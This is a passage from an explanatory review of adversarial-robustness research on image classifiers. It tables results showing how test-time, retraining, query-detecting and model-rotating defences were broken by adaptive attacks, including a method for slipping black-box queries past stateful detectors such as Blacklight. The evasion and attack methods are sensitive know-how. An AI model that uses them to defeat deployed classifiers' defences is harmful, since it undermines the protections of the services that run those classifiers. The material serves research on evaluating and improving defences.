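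Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, found a simple attack that removed nearly all of the gain. They ran PGD on the fixed model 14 times for each picture, with different starting points and target classes. From the results they kept the picture on which the model was most confident in a wrong answer. Dent makes a model surer of whatever it already believes, so a confident mistake is likely to remain one. These are their results for the same robust self-training model, on 1,000 test pictures:

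| Model and attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed model, AutoAttack | 57.3% |
| Dent+, AutoAttack on the adapting model | 80.1% |
| Dent+, AutoAttack examples made on the fixed model | 61.7% |
| Dent+, confident PGD examples made on the fixed model | 58.4% |
| Dent+, the same, with the attacker ordering the pictures | 51.8% |

Across seven robust models, Dent+'s accuracy ranged from 0.6 points below the fixed model's to 2.4 points above it under the best attack that kept the pictures in their natural order. When the attacker could also choose the order, Dent+ was less accurate than the fixed model in all seven cases. The attacker collected up to 256 pictures and sorted them by label, so each batch contained only some of the classes. Sorting probably did so much damage because Dent+ pushes the model to spread its answers across all the classes.

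The attacker did not need to track Dent's updates. Updating a model in response to its input does little good if the attacker can prepare an image that the model still misclassifies after the update.

### Nine adaptive defences tested again

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined nine other defences that run an iterative procedure while classifying a picture. Seven of them alter the picture before classifying it, and the other two, SODEF and closed-loop control, change the computation inside the network. The attacker knew all the weights and the procedure, but not the random draws. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10, except for closed-loop control, where it was 2/255:

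| Defence | What it does | Original test | New test | Fixed model alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Adds a layer designed to settle into stable states | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Hedge defence | Raises the model's loss summed over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | Raises confidence in the first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| AID-purifier | Makes the picture look unattacked to a second network | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
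| Natural supervision | Makes varied copies of the picture look alike to a second network | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Closed-loop control | Corrects values inside the network | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| SOAP | Makes varied copies get matching answers | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ATLD+ | Makes the picture look unattacked to a second network | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| ADP | Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

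The first five defences in the table used an adversarially trained model. Four of them made it less robust, and the anti-adversary defence made no difference. The other four defences in the table started with models that had little or no robustness. ADP improved on its model by 33.7 points, but Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model scores 44.0% under AutoAttack and needs no extra computation for each image.

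In several of the original tests, developers made adversarial examples by running AutoAttack on the fixed model, then passed them to the full defence. This method was flawed because AutoAttack returns the original picture when it fails, which happens often against a robust model, so many of the "attacked" pictures were unaltered. For SODEF, Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy with pictures made this way. When they always used the altered picture with the highest loss, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

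The anti-adversary defence could not have worked, because it changes the picture to make the model more confident in its first prediction. Apart from rare rounding errors, the prediction stays the same, and the higher confidence only hides the gradient. Croce and colleagues confirmed this with RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the model's predicted labels. With 10,000 queries per picture, RayS left the defended and undefended models with the same accuracy, 66.6%. A white-box attack reduced both to 63.7%.

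The other defences each required a different attack. SOAP adjusts the picture in several steps, and an attack that averaged the gradients from all the intermediate pictures lowered its accuracy to 3.7%. Closed-loop control's developers had argued that adaptive attacks were infeasible and reported about 50% accuracy. The same test on a newly trained network gave 34.5%, and an attack using an approximate gradient reduced that to 5.6%. ADP's developers had used a rough approximation of its gradient, although the exact one was available. An attack using exact gradients, averaged over 200 random draws at each step, halved ADP's accuracy in ten steps.

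AID-purifier did better on photographs of house numbers. It kept 25.0% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 10.5% for the underlying fixed model. But that model was unusually weak, and standard adversarial training can exceed 40% on these photographs.

Croce and colleagues had to use a smaller batch for the natural supervision defence, which may have weakened it. They stress that nine failures do not rule out the whole approach. Diffusion purification, the best known defence of this kind since then, lost most of its apparent robustness in 2025 tests.

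These failures are weaker evidence about Goodfellow's proposal than they might seem. Most of the nine reset for every picture, so the same picture always has the same chance of each answer. By Goodfellow's standard, they are fixed models whose classification rule takes a lot of computation. Dent is nearly the same, because it resets after each batch and an attacker can resubmit the whole batch. A model that keeps changing in response to the inputs it has seen needs a different test.

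### Models that retrain during use

Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC) keeps the changes it makes to the model from one picture to the next. It stores the training pictures along with adversarial versions of them. When a new picture arrives, RMC finds the 1,024 stored pictures most similar to it and trains the model further on those before the model classifies the new one.

Chen and colleagues attacked RMC by predicting how it would change the model. The attacker makes adversarial examples for a known model and runs a private copy of the defence on them, which produces a new model. The attacker then looks for pictures that fool both models, runs the defence again, and repeats the process. After ten rounds, the best examples fool a range of models that the defence might produce.

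The attacker could not see the defender's random numbers or how the real model had changed, but the attack still reduced RMC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 39.6%. Weaker attacks had left it at 71.7% or higher, and the adversarially trained model on its own scored 44.3%. RMC raised clean accuracy from 83.2% to 90.9%, so it traded robustness for clean accuracy.

Chen and colleagues had the one clear success, using a cruder method. The defender waited for each batch of test pictures, then adversarially trained a new model from scratch with fresh random numbers. The attacker trained ten models in the same way and searched for pictures that fooled them all. On CIFAR-10, the new model kept 54.1% accuracy under the best attack, while a fixed model kept 45.3%. On MNIST, the figures were 94.3% and 86.6%.

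Most of this gain probably comes from secrecy, because the attacker knew how the defender trained the model but never had its weights. Mądry and colleagues' fixed network had also done much better against adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy than against those made with its own weights. The gain does support Goodfellow's view that changes have to depend on something the attacker cannot see, but training a new network for every batch is far too slow for most services.

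Rejecting suspicious pictures during use has been less reliable. URejectron trains a second network to distinguish incoming pictures from the training data, and rejects those that look different. It has a mathematical guarantee for simple classifiers. When Chen and colleagues tried it with a deep network on traffic signs, it worked against adversarial examples from PGD but not against those from another attack. It also rejected slightly brightened pictures, although the classifier labelled 98.9% of them correctly.

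### Remembering earlier queries

In all of these tests except the one with RayS, the attacker had either the defended model's weights or the means to train similar models. An attacker who can only use the service must learn about the model by sending it images, which the defender can record.

Goodfellow's simplest suggestion is a model that memorises its inputs and refuses repeats. This stops the most basic form of the test set attack, but changing one pixel value by one step out of 255 is enough to make a picture that no longer counts as a repeat. A CIFAR-10 picture has up to 6,144 such near-copies, and nearly all of them will fool the model if the original does. To stop them, the model has to recognise similar pictures as well as identical ones.

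In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner built a defence that stores each user's recent queries as short codes. A network produces the codes and gives similar ones to slightly altered copies of a picture. If a new query is too close to many earlier ones, the system flags a possible attack and can ban the account. Black-box attacks are easy to spot this way because they usually send thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. The paper also describes a way around the defence, in which the attacker transforms each query to hide that the queries are related.

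An attacker with many accounts can spread the queries so that no single account looks suspicious. *Blacklight* (2022), by Li, Shan and colleagues, therefore compares queries from all users. It rounds each picture's pixel values, computes short numerical fingerprints of many overlapping stretches of the picture, and keeps a small selection of them. Two pictures that share many fingerprints are probably versions of the same picture. Blacklight usually detected the black-box attacks of its time within a handful of queries.

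Attackers then learned to make their queries just different enough to avoid detection. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Feng, Hooda and colleagues point out that a refusal gives the attacker information. Their attacker first sends test queries to find out how similar two pictures can be before the system refuses one. The attacker then runs an ordinary black-box attack with larger steps and more widely spaced queries, and replaces any query that the system refuses. On several datasets, this raised the success rate against recent detectors, including Blacklight, from almost 0% to almost 100%.

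A record of queries does not protect against attackers who never send similar pictures, such as Goodfellow's propagandist or someone who prepares each adversarial example on another model.

Feng and colleagues' attack adapts, but the detectors it defeated kept the same rules throughout. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2025) let both the attacker and the defence learn. They trained both with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The attackers were black-box, meaning they saw only the model's decisions, and the defences controlled how the system responded to queries. They found that a robust model also needs such defences, but adaptive attackers could get around them, so the defences had to adapt too. This is the closest test so far of Goodfellow's idea of a moving target, though it covers only black-box attackers.

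### Rotating models

A service can also switch between models so that attackers have less time to study any one of them. *Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) builds a pool of models by copying one original, adding noise to each copy's weights, and retraining the copies, some of them adversarially. It answers each query with the most confident prediction from the pool. After a set number of queries, it replaces the pool with another prepared in advance.

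Rotation interrupts an attacker who is slowly building an adversarial example through queries. It does much less against examples that work on many models, as most of those in Shan and colleagues' tests did. The retraining experiment by Chen and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much rotation helps when every model is adversarially trained. Using a completely new model for every batch, with weights the attacker never saw, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about nine points.
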